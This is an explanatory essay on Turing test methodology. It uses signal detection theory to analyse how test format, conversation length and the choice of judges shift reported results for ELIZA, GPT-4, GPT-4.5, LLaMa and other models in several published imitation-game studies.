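# How test format, conversation length and the choice of judges change the results of Turing tests

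## What an imitation test is and what its designer must decide

In an imitation test, better known as a Turing test, a person converses with a hidden partner, usually by typing, and must say whether that partner is a human or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. The person who asks the questions and gives the verdict is the judge (Turing wrote "interrogator"). The parties under judgment are the witnesses, also Turing's word. Roughly, a machine passes when judges cannot tell it from a human witness.

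Experiments disagree on whether machines pass the Turing test, a practical question that comes before the one philosophers have mostly argued over, which is what a pass would prove about thinking. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reported that judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 73% of games, which lasted up to five minutes. GPT-4.5 is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, and the experimenters had told it to play a particular character. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older model from the same company, in 36 of 37 games. The models differed, but so did the instructions to the machine, the time allowed, the setting and the participants, and any of these might explain part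 of the gap.

### Turing's game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a parlour game that involves no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and a judge (C) of either sex sits in another. The judge knows the two witnesses only as X and Y, questions both, and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The answers travel by teleprinter so that voices don't reveal who is who. A tries to make the judge answer wrongly. Asked about his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches. B tries to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but this doesn't help because the man can type the same words.

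Then a machine takes A's place. Turing's new question was whether the judge would decide wrongly as often in this game as in the game between a man and a woman. The machine therefore has to match the man's success at passing for a woman. Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004) treats the man-woman game as part of the scoring, which fits Turing's wording better than dismissing it as a distraction, as some commentators have. Few experimenters have run both games. Temtsin and colleagues did, and GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of Turing's standard. Judges correctly identified it in 36 of 37 games, but were right in only 16 of 37 man-woman games.

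Turing was less clear about whom the machine should imitate. Read literally, his first description has a woman play B, so the machine must pass for a woman. Eight pages later, he has a man play B. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counted four pairings of witnesses in the paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and man, and machine and machine. Most experimenters now follow what Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, calls the standard reading, in which the machine imitates a human being and B may be of either sex.

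The paper's best-known numbers come from Turing's prediction that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Random guessing would be right half the time, so Turing was predicting that judges might still do noticeably better than chance. Whether the corresponding 30% error rate is also a pass mark remains in dispute. He mentioned using a number of judges and compiling statistics, but put the idea aside because his question concerned imaginable computers, not those working at the time.

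Gonçalves concludes from these changes that the game was a thought experiment, which Turing varied to suit the objection he was answering, and that nobody has ever run a real Turing test. The historical case is good, but it does not help anyone who wants to find out how well people recognise machines, and who must still turn a page or two of description into a procedure.

### The jury of 1952

Turing had already described a restricted version in 1948, with chess in place of conversation. In the passage that Proudfoot quotes, a weak player, C, plays either another weak player or a "paper machine", a chess program that a person works through by hand. C may find it hard to tell which one he is playing. C faces only one opponent at a time, so he can't compare two players side by side.

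The one-witness form returned in January 1952, when the BBC broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion between Turing, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the mathematician Max Newman. Turing replaced the lone judge with a jury. The jury judges many times, and sometimes the witness is a man. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors, though Turing gave no figure. According to Proudfoot's IEEE Spectrum article *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the jurors could ask anything, and the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. Turing expected it to take at least a hundred years for a machine to pass on those terms.

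Turing also noticed a flaw in the format. A juror who dreads the embarrassment of being fooled by a machine can answer "machine" every time, without proper thought. The encyclopedia entry *The Turing Test* (Proudfoot, 2024) draws attention to this warning, which is a fair description of a problem that experimenters now measure.

Turing added that the jurors "should not be expert about machines". His reasons have to be inferred. In his 1948 report he had written that whether we see intelligence in a thing depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, and that we are little tempted to see it once we can explain and predict the thing's behaviour. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, infers that Turing expected experts to explain away the machine's performance. He also suggests a second motive, that a verdict from ordinary people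 would show a change in how the public thinks of machines. If the first inference is right, Turing excluded experts because he expected them to be prejudiced, not because they would be too good at the task.

### What Turing left open

Requiring judges to be "average" and "not expert" therefore settles only part of the choice. It rules some people out, but it doesn't specify whether the judges should be students or pensioners, or whether someone who talks to a chatbot every day counts as an expert. Temtsin and colleagues did not allow anyone from computer science or philosophy to take part in their human-computer game, or anyone with expertise in psychology to take part in their man-woman game. Jones and Bergen recruited psychology undergraduates for one study and workers from Prolific, an online recruitment site, for another.

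Turing specified even less about the human witnesses, saying only that they are a man or a woman. He did not say how old they should be, what their first language should be, or whether they should have anything in common with the judge. Yet a machine that has to look as human as a fluent adult faces a harder task than one compared with a child. Proudfoot points out that an experimenter can make the test easier or harder by changing the human player.

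The designer must also decide what to tell each participant about their role. In Turing's game, B's job is to help the judge. Real participants need to be told their roles, and some still misunderstand them, which forced Temtsin and colleagues to discard eight of their 84 games. In "Human or Not?", a large online game of two-minute chats, some human players did roughly the opposite of B's job and posed as chatbots to mislead their partners.

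The designer must also decide whether it is legitimate to give the machine instructions meant to help it pass. Gonçalves argues that Turing admitted only machines that nobody had engineered specifically to pass. In a 1951 lecture Turing did say that arranging a machine's education to produce an intended result would be a gross form of cheating. But in the 1950 paper he had a machine programmed for the game put deliberate mistakes into its arithmetic, and in 1952 he allowed tricks. These statements are hard to reconcile fully, so experimenters who write a persona prompt (instructions that give the machine a human character and style to play) and critics who object to it can both cite Turing in support.

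Turing gave the players and the judge no reward or penalty that depended on the outcome. Modern participants usually receive money or course credit just for taking part, and Jones and Bergen suggest that rewarding correct verdicts might make judges more discerning.

It is unclear whether Turing meant the test to last five minutes. Jones and Bergen take this as his suggested length, but Proudfoot replies that the five minutes belong to his forecast and that he never said there had to be a limit. Turing also didn't specify the number of games or the layout of the rooms. Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow him as closely as possible, but still had to make many sensible decisions of their own. They put the judge in a room with two laptops, one for each witness, gave everyone a practice session with a dummy chatbot, and let the conversation run until the judge stuck a note reading "HUMAN" on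 one machine and "COMPUTER" on the other.

### How to count the verdicts

In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human or machine. The simplest measure for this format is the pass rate, the share of conversations in which judges call the witness human. Experimenters report separate pass rates for machines and people. The human rate is needed because judges regularly mistake real people for machines, an error researchers call the confederate effect.

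In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one machine and says which is which. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. Guessing produces a win rate of 50%. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. The machine wins only when the judge is wrong, so in this format the win rate and judge accuracy add up to 100%. If the machine wins 20 games out of 50, its win rate is 40% and the judges' accuracy is 60%.

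A two-party test has no such simple relation. Suppose two panels of judges each hold 100 conversations, 50 with the same machine and 50 with people, and reach the following verdicts.

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Machine judged human | 25 of 50 (50%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| People judged human | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Correct verdicts | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Both panels are right 60% of the time, and both judge people to be human 20 percentage points more often than the machine. Yet the same machine has a pass rate of 50% with one panel and 30% with the other, because the second panel is more inclined to answer "machine" about both people and the program.

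Psychologists distinguish sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a judge can tell humans from machines, apart from any leaning towards one answer. Response bias, written c, is that leaning. The two panels have the same sensitivity and opposite biases, and Turing's embarrassed juror, who answers "machine" to everything, has an extreme bias and no sensitivity. A pass rate calculated only for the machine depends on both, so a high rate could mean either that the machine was convincing or that the judges were inclined to answer "human".

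### ELIZA as a check on the judges

None of these measures can distinguish a judge who can't tell the human from the machine from one who isn't trying. This matters in a three-party test because the usual evidence for a pass is that judges did no better than 50%, and bored participants who click at random will also score about 50%, whatever machine they face.

The common remedy is to include a machine that an attentive judge ought to catch, such as ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA uses hand-written rules to pick out phrases from what the user types and return them as questions, as a psychotherapist might. It has no knowledge of the world. Weizenbaum wanted to know whether people would credit so simple a program with intelligence. Many did, so the tendency to attribute human qualities to simple programs is called the ELIZA effect.

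Jones and Bergen included ELIZA among their witnesses to check that judges were not choosing at random. Judges picked ELIZA over the real person in 23% of games of up to five minutes, and in 17% of fifteen-minute games in a later study. A rate near 50% would have made the results for the language models meaningless, but these rates are low enough to rule out random clicking as the explanation for those results. The check applies to the judges as a group, not to each judge, because in the shorter games each judge met either ELIZA or GPT-4o, a language model, as the weak opponent. It also shows only that judges could handle an easy case. A judge who pays enough attention to identify ELIZA can still give up early on a harder opponent.

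Carelessness does not fully explain ELIZA's 23% win rate. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they did not think an AI would be so rude. GPT-4o, with only minimal instructions, won 21% of its games, no better than ELIZA, which dates from the 1960s. Judges were evidently comparing each witness with their own idea of how a machine behaves, and ELIZA did not fit it.

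Anyone who sets up an imitation test therefore has a series of choices to make, and each of them can move the result:

- whether the judge meets one witness or two;
- how long the conversation lasts;
- what the machine is to play, and how quickly and in what form its messages arrive;
- which judges to recruit, with what expectations of humans and machines;
- whether those judges should have any expertise;
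- whether other readers, human or software, go over the transcripts afterwards for differences that the judges missed;
- which people serve as the human witnesses;
- what pass criterion, or rule for turning verdicts into "passed" or "failed", to apply.

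## One witness or two: how the format changes the number

In a three-party test, the judge talks to two witnesses and can compare the machine with a real human, while the judge in a two-party test has to compare the only witness with a remembered or imagined human. Jones and Bergen expected the three-party test to be harder for machines for this reason, and also because the judge knows that exactly one of the witnesses is a machine. In a two-party test, the judge usually knows only that the witness could be either.

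Judges can be badly wrong about the proportion of witnesses who are human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) randomly assigned each judge to one of four witnesses: a person, ELIZA, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Only about a quarter of the witnesses were human. The instructions said that the witness would be a human or an AI but didn't give the odds, and the published results work out to "human" verdicts in about 48% of games. Judges behaved roughly as if the odds were even. Had they known the true mix, they would have had good reason to answer "machine" more often, which would have lowered every machine's pass rate even if its replies had been the same.

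With two witnesses, a judge's general leaning toward answering "human" or "machine" also doesn't help them choose. In a three-party test, even Turing's embarrassed juror must pick one witness as the human, and suspecting both equally gives no reason to pick either.

A forced choice has its own bias, which *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* calls position bias. For example, a judge may prefer the left-hand window. Experimenters can place the machine on the left or right at random so that this preference favours neither witness, but it still lowers accuracy, because a judge who always picks the left-hand window is right only half the time.

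The two-party test has advantages too. Jones and Bergen chose it in 2024 partly because it is easier to run, and partly because a three-party result also depends on how human the other witness seems. If that person gives dull, evasive answers, even a mediocre machine can be judged to be the human.

### The arithmetic of the two formats

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people detect faint sounds and lights, quantifies these differences. Suppose a single number can represent how human the witness seems to the judge in each conversation. This number varies from one conversation to the next, so the numbers for people form one distribution and the numbers for machines form another, usually lower. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard version, in which both are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation. Sensitivity,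 d′, is the distance between their means, in standard deviations.

In a two-party test, the judge answers "human" when the impression exceeds some cut-off. Response bias, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two means to that cut-off. It is positive when the judge needs more convincing to answer "human" and negative when the judge needs less.

Write Φ(x) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. Then:

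- P("human" | human) = Φ(d′/2 − c) in a two-party test
- P("human" | machine) = Φ(−d′/2 − c) in a two-party test
- judge accuracy = Φ(d′/√2) in a three-party test

The last formula doesn't contain c because a judge with two witnesses picks whichever seems more human, so only the difference between the two impressions matters. On average, that difference is d′ in the human's favour. If the two impressions vary independently, their variances add, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The judge is right when the difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2), and the machine wins the remaining games.

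Take a machine and a group of judges with d′ = 1, and change only the judges' leaning.

| Judges' leaning | c | People judged human | Machine judged human | Machine's three-party win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards "machine" | +0.5 | 50% | 16% | 24% |
| None | 0 | 69% | 31% | 24% |
| Towards "human" | −0.5 | 84% | 50% | 24% |

The machine's pass rate triples while its win rate stays where it was. (The 24% agrees with *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)*, which gives about 76% correct for a forced choice at d′ = 1 when the observer favours neither position.)

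Rational judges can produce a swing of this size. Landy derives the best cut-off from how common each kind of case is and how bad each kind of mistake is. When both mistakes are equally bad, the best c is the natural logarithm of P(machine)/P(human), divided by d′. With d′ = 1, a c of +0.5 is right for a judge who expects 62% of partners to be machines, and a c of −0.5 for one who expects 38%. Two rational judges of equal ability could therefore give the same machine pass rates of 16% and 50% because they expected somewhat different proportions of machines. Judging one mistake to be worse than the other, as the embarrassed juror does, has the same effect.

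Accuracy changes with the format even when the judge is unbiased. At d′ = 1, an unbiased judge is right 69% of the time with one witness and 76% of the time with two, because two impressions carry more information than one. So 70% accuracy is a better performance with one witness than with two.

### Two-party results, converted

The formulas can also be inverted to calculate d′, which requires both the human and the machine pass rates. If z is the inverse of Φ, then d′ is z of the human pass rate minus z of the machine pass rate. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives this standard calculation in terms of hits and false alarms. Here, a hit is a "human" verdict on a person, and a false alarm is a "human" verdict on a machine.

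The largest body of two-party data comes from *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), an online game run by AI21 Labs. In its first month, more than 1.5 million people held over 10 million two-minute conversations, usually with four or five messages from each side. Players took turns and had 20 seconds to write each message, with a limit of 100 characters. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2, and played a wide range of personas. Players correctly identified their partner as human or bot in 68% of games. They were right in 60% of games with a bot and 73% of games with a human.

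Jannai and colleagues compared their overall accuracy of 68% with the 70% in Turing's forecast. However, the 68% depends on the mix of partners, and Turing was forecasting the result of a game with two witnesses. Bots passed in 40% of games and people in 73%, so roughly three-fifths of the partners must have been human for overall accuracy to be 68%. The same pass rates give a d′ of 0.87 and an expected three-party accuracy of 73%, slightly above Turing's figure. Some players pretended to be bots, which lowered the human pass rate and therefore the estimate of d′, so the comparison would be even less favourable to the machines without them.

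The other main two-party results come from Jones, Bergen and their students. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online test in which GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with the most successful of many prompts, while people passed in 66%. Reporting the best of many prompts tends to overstate the machine's pass rate, because some of that prompt's lead may be luck, so the prompt needed a fresh test.

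In their 2024 study, Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 500 people through Prolific, of whom about 100 served as human witnesses and the rest as judges. Each judge played one game of up to five minutes. Judges waited about as long for a machine as for a person, so that the delay before the game would not reveal which one they were talking to. GPT-4, with a lightly edited version of the winning prompt, passed in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and people in 67%. The later published version of the study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), added a replication with undergraduates, in which GPT-4o passed in 77% of games and people in 71%.

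The last two columns of this table are conversions of the published pass rates, and nobody ran the three-party games that they describe.

| Study | Machine | Machine pass rate | Human pass rate | d′ | Expected three-party win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, 2023 | Various bots | 40% | 73% | 0.87 | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 66% | 0.42 | 38% |
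| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | ELIZA | 22% | 67% | 1.21 | 20% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 50% | 67% | 0.44 | 38% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 0.34 | 41% |
| Jones and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | −0.19 | 55% |

The format matters most for interpreting the 2024 GPT-4 result. Judges had some ability to tell GPT-4 from people (d′ = 0.34), although its 54% pass rate suggests, as the paper's title does, that they could do no better than chance. They called people human in 67% of games, and they leaned towards answering "human" (c = −0.27). Without that leaning, GPT-4 should win just over 40% of three-party games. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, explains the discrepancy by logic alone, since a verdict on one witness settles the verdict on the other only in a three-party test. A 50% pass rate therefore means something different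 in each format, which matters for deciding what counts as a pass.

### How far to trust the conversion

With only about 100 games per witness, sampling error alone means GPT-4's d′ could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 0.7, and its expected win rate from about 50% down to 31%. The conversion also rests on several assumptions, some of them doubtful.

It assumes that impressions of people and of machines are normally distributed and equally spread out. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal spread particularly suspect and point out that yes-or-no answers can't test it, although graded ratings can. Jones and Bergen asked judges how confident they were, so their data might allow such a test. In 11 datasets on visual detection, *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* found that d′ averaged 36% more than a measure that allows for unequal spread. Conversations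 may well differ from visual detection, but if the same correction applied to GPT-4, its expected win rate would rise from 41% to 43%.

It also treats all judges as having the same cut-off. Each judge in the 2024 study played a single game, so the pass rates combine the verdicts of about 400 people, some surely more suspicious than others. Those differences lower the d′ estimated from the two-party results, but they don't affect a judge's choice between two witnesses. If cut-offs varied as much from judge to judge as impressions did from game to game, the real d′ would be 0.48 and the expected win rate 37%.

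The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the judge learns as much about each of two witnesses as about a single one. Under a five-minute limit, two witnesses have to share the attention that one would get alone. If every message adds an equal and independent amount of evidence, d′ grows with the square root of the number of messages, so halving the messages per witness divides d′ by √2. That exactly cancels the extra accuracy from having two impressions. The two-witness format still removes any leaning towards "human" or "machine", but the judge is no more accurate than an unbiased judge who spent the whole five minutes with one witness. The size of this loss depends on how fast people type and how well they handle two chats at once. Temtsin and colleagues had their judges practise simultaneous chatting before the game.

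### The three-party test of 2026

Jones and Bergen then ran the three-party test themselves, with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness, in random order. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen and sent the first message in each, and neither witness could read the other's conversation. Over four rounds as judge, a participant met one machine from each of four groups: GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, LLaMa-3.1-405B (a large model from Meta) with a similar prompt, one of these two models without the persona prompt, and a weak opponent (ELIZA or GPT-4o). Participants received no feedback between rounds. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. Their median length was 4.2 minutes, against a limit of five, and eight messages per conversation, or about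 four from each side.

| Machine | Games won | Win rate | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 185 of 254 | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 139 of 247 | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| ELIZA | 31 of 133 | 23% | 18% | 27% |

ELIZA gives a rough check on the conversion. It is the only machine from the 2024 study that played again in 2026, and nobody retrains or prompts it. Its two-party results implied a three-party win rate of 20%, and its actual rate was 23%. One agreement proves little, especially since the judges and human witnesses had changed, but a large error in the formulas would probably have shown up.

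GPT-4.5's result corresponds to a d′ of about −0.86, so it usually seemed more human than the person it played against. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values of d′ to sampling error or to people giving the opposite answer from the one they intended, but neither explanation fits here, because the win rate was well above 50% in both groups of participants and the same judges usually got ELIZA right. The judges evidently noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and a person but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A second witness prevents a judge from leaning towards "human" or "machine" in general, but it can't correct a mistaken idea of what people are like in a chat.

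For the same reason, a win rate close to 50% is weaker evidence than it appears. Jones and Bergen argue that a machine that reaches 50% in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a human, whereas a machine that does well with one witness at a time might only be easy to mistake for a human. This is true if every judge is guessing, but the win rate would also be 50% if half the judges were always right and half always wrong, even though every judge could then tell the witnesses apart. LLaMa's 56% is a milder case, an average of 45% among students and 65% among Prolific workers.

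Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, raise two other objections to this design. A judge who has caught one machine may look for the same habits in the next and be misled if it has different ones. People who read the instructions for both roles and keep switching between them may also lose track of what they are supposed to do. Either problem might have made the judges somewhat less accurate, but neither seems enough to explain a 73% win rate.

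### Comparisons that change more than the format

Two-party and three-party studies can differ in more than the number of witnesses, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the second witness. GPT-4o passed in 77% of two-party games with undergraduates in 2025 and won 21% of three-party games in 2026, a difference of 56 percentage points. But it had a persona prompt in the first study and none in the second. According to the formulas, its win rate would have been about 55% if only the format had changed. Results can also vary widely between studies with the same format. GPT-3.5 passed in 20% of two-party games in 2023 and 50% in 2024, after changes to the prompt and the participants.

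Small samples also create apparent conflicts. Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría reported in 2025 that judges in a three-party test identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten, which seems inconsistent with a two-party pass rate of 54%. According to Giunti's analysis, nine out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy between 56% and 99%. The 2024 two-party data imply an accuracy of 59%, which is just inside that range even before allowing for differences in prompt and time limit.

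Rahimov and colleagues came closer to a proper comparison by testing one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in both formats. In the simple version, judges recruited on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the enhanced version, judges had five minutes with a person and a machine side by side. With a persona prompt, accuracy rose from 44% (18 of 41 judges) to 71% (22 of 31). Without one, it rose from 68% (28 of 41) to 93% (27 of 29).

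Besides adding a second witness, the enhanced version gave judges more time, required them to pass a quiz on the instructions and let them double their 50-cent fee by answering correctly. The human witness could earn the same bonus, and so had a reason to help. In the simple version the partner was always a machine, so accuracy was just the share of "machine" verdicts, and a judge who gave that answer without reading the conversation would have scored 100%.

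Without a human pass rate, d′ can't be calculated directly for the simple version, but it is still possible to test whether the format alone could have produced the improvement. If d′ was the same as in the enhanced version, judges in the simple version must have leaned towards "human" with a c of −0.54 with the persona prompt and −0.57 without it to be wrong as often as they were. These values are close enough that a single leaning could explain both results without any effect from the extra time, the quiz or the money. However, it is about twice the leaning of the judges in the 2024 GPT-4 study, so the second witness probably wasn't the whole cause. Separating the causes would take an experiment that randomly assigned judges to one witness or two and kept everything else the same.

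### Everyone judges everyone

Some experimenters have moved further from Turing's arrangement by putting several people and machines into one conversation. In *The Turing Game*, Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues (2025) had two people and one chatbot play together. The people tried to find each other, and the chatbot tried to pass as one of them. Each person is therefore both judge and witness, and has a reason to be recognisable as human.

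Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, dropped the distinction between judges and witnesses. Their 17 human participants and 19 AI agents met in rooms of four, under the names A, B, C and D, and talked for three minutes without a set topic. Everyone, including the AI agents, then had to say which of the others were human, without knowing how many humans were in the room. The agents ran on four fairly small models that anyone can download, the largest being OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

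Human judges reached an accuracy of 72%, and AI judges 47%. Di Maio and colleagues describe an answer as correct only if it names every human in the room and nobody else. By that standard, guessing would succeed one time in eight, and 72% would be impressive. But their other figures fit a more lenient count, in which each label is scored separately. Human judges found 66% of the humans and were right about half of the participants they marked as human. On this count, a judge who marked everyone as a machine would also score 72%, because half of the human judges' "human" labels were wrong. That score implies that about 28% of the other participants were human.

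Even so, the judges could tell people from machines to some extent. The same figures imply that they marked 66% of people and only about 25% of machines as human, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. (These rates are reconstructed, and one caption in the paper reverses the categories.) The accuracy looks unimpressive because machines were so common in the rooms that a judge could score well by always answering "machine". A three-party test avoids this problem because it always has one human witness and one machine witness.

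Group conversation also gives judges uneven amounts of evidence about each witness. The AI agents in the Turing Hotel sent about three and a half times as many messages as the people did, and their messages were more than three times as long. Judges often had only a few short lines from each human in a three-minute group chat. In a private chat, a judge can ask another question if the witness has said little.

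## How long the conversation lasts

Time limits have ranged from two minutes, in "Human or Not?", to 25 minutes, in some years of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. Games in one untimed Finnish series lasted 30 to 100 minutes, and a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor calls for two-hour interviews. Most recent studies allow five minutes, and Temtsin and colleagues suspect that machines have passed because the limits are so short. If so, the lack of time may have contributed as much as the model to GPT-4.5's 73% win rate.

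### What more time can add

A judge with more time can ask more questions and return to earlier answers. A witness who claims to be a nurse can deflect one question about the job with a joke, but it is harder to keep invented details about a ward and a shift pattern consistent for twenty minutes.

By the square-root rule for independent messages, a conversation four times as long doubles d′. In a three-party test, judges who were right 70% of the time would then be right 85% of the time. But judges who were right only 30% of the time, because they took the machine's habits for human ones, would drop to 15%, and judges at 50% would stay there. Longer conversations of this kind therefore move the result further from 50% in whichever direction the judges' cues already led them. A judge who wrongly takes slang as a sign of a real person will see more of it in a longer chat and become more confident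 in the wrong answer.

Messages in a real conversation are seldom independent, so a judge who has read nine chatty replies learns little from a tenth. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of their five-minute games, and questions about the weather were among the least effective that judges asked. Extending a game from five minutes to fifteen may barely help judges who spend the time on small talk.

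Judges may also get tired. Rahimov and colleagues point out that the Prolific workers became less accurate as they completed more games, the opposite of what we would expect if practice helped. The undergraduates' accuracy did not vary with the number of games they had completed.

Length can affect the machine as well. *X-TURING* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 imitated a particular person after seeing samples of that person's chats. Its pass rate was 52% after three turns, 39% after ten and 13% after 110. In the 110-turn condition, software generated the first hundred turns and the judges read only the last ten, so extra evidence can't explain the fall from 39% to 13%. More probably, GPT-4 drifted from the style it was supposed to imitate. A live human partner might have steered it differently, and newer models may drift less, but the result shows that a long conversation can make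 the machine perform worse even when the judges have no more evidence.

### Minutes, messages and the decision to stop

The length of a conversation in minutes is a poor measure of how much evidence a judge has. Players of "Human or Not?" exchanged about as many messages in two minutes as judge and witness did in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, though "Human or Not?" limited each message to 100 characters and Jones and Bergen allowed 300. Rahimov and colleagues counted 14 messages per conversation in their own experiments and eight in Jones and Bergen's, although their own longest games also stopped at five minutes.

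A machine can also use up the game time by giving long answers. In the preprint of the three-party study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the software delayed each machine message by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing. A 30-character reply took at least ten seconds, and a reply at the 300-character limit would have taken a minute and a half, nearly a third of the game. Temtsin and colleagues call this "stealing time", since the witness then faces fewer questions. The persona prompt asked for very short messages, so GPT-4.5 probably gained little this way, but a more talkative machine might have gained a lot.

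Results also depend on who ends the conversation. If judges can stop when they feel ready, they will finish easy games quickly and spend longer on hard ones. Short games will then have the most accurate verdicts, even if extra time helps every judge.

Judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games could give an early verdict, which complicates the analysis of game length. Overall, judges were slightly more accurate in longer games, but the relationship was not statistically significant (P = 0.17). For ELIZA, they were less accurate in longer games (P = 0.04), as one would expect if the judges who recognised it stopped at once and the others kept asking. For LLaMa, they were more accurate in longer games (P = 0.01), perhaps because the extra time helped or because careful judges used more of it. Testing four models separately also makes a chance finding more likely, and none of the relationships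 was significant when Jones and Bergen counted messages instead of minutes.

### Games without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues did not limit the length of either their machine game or their man-woman game. Their 185 participants, from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, each played once, in one role, and had to wait for a reply before sending another message. The experimenters counted each game as ending at its last message.

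| | GPT-4-Turbo and a person | Man and woman |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 36 of 37 (97%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 88% to 100% | 28% to 59% |
| Mean duration | 14 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Median duration | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |

Judges spent ten minutes longer on the man-woman game and did no better than guessing. They probably took longer because the task was harder, an explanation Temtsin and colleagues also consider, so this result doesn't show that longer conversations make judges less accurate.

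They ran a regression to separate the two influences, predicting correct verdicts from game type and duration. Game type mattered a great deal, while duration had no significant effect (p = 0.17). This is weak evidence that duration doesn't matter. The published coefficients imply that ten more minutes multiply the odds of a correct verdict by about 1.6, which would raise accuracy in the man-woman game from 43% to 55%. The margin of error runs from a small drop in the odds to a threefold increase.

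Nearly all of that information must also come from the man-woman games, because judges made only one mistake about GPT-4-Turbo, which is too few to show whether mistakes are more common in short games or long ones. Four games ended within five minutes, all with correct verdicts, but those judges had chosen to stop, so their success doesn't show that the others could have judged correctly in the same time.

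The regression therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4-Turbo would have passed with a five-minute limit. Rahimov and colleagues nevertheless interpret the 97% as evidence that longer conversations help judges. The most comparable five-minute result, which allows a rough check, is from Jones and Bergen's study, where undergraduates correctly identified GPT-4o, which had minimal instructions, in 45 of 54 games (83%). If three times as much conversation multiplied d′ by the square root of three, their accuracy would rise to 95%. Extra time could therefore account for most of the gap between the two results, although the models, prompts and universities also differed.

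Judges were right about GPT-4.5 in only 27% of games, so by the same arithmetic, more evidence of the same kind would have made them wrong more often. A longer game could reverse GPT-4.5's result only if the later messages contained a kind of evidence that the early ones lacked.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen addressed the objection in a third, preregistered study. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, who played 396 three-party games. Judges could no longer give an early verdict, so every game ran for the full fifteen minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages, compared with eight in the shorter games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had since withdrawn, and was given the same persona prompt. The table compares the results with those of the earlier Prolific group.

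| Machine | Win rate, up to 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, then GPT-5, with persona | 111 of 147 (76%) | 89 of 150 (59%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 90 of 139 (65%) | 84 of 151 (56%) |
| ELIZA | 20 of 73 (27%) | 16 of 95 (17%) |

Judges did not do significantly better than chance against GPT-5 or LLaMa, so both machines passed by Jones and Bergen's criterion. Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not produce their earlier results. Citing the same figures, Temtsin and colleagues stress that the machines' lead had narrowed, and ask what would happen in a longer game or one with no time limit.

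The narrowing is largest in the first row, where the win rate fell by 16 percentage points. That is more than chance would normally produce (z is about 3), but the two figures come from different models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and the newer model isn't necessarily better at playing this character.

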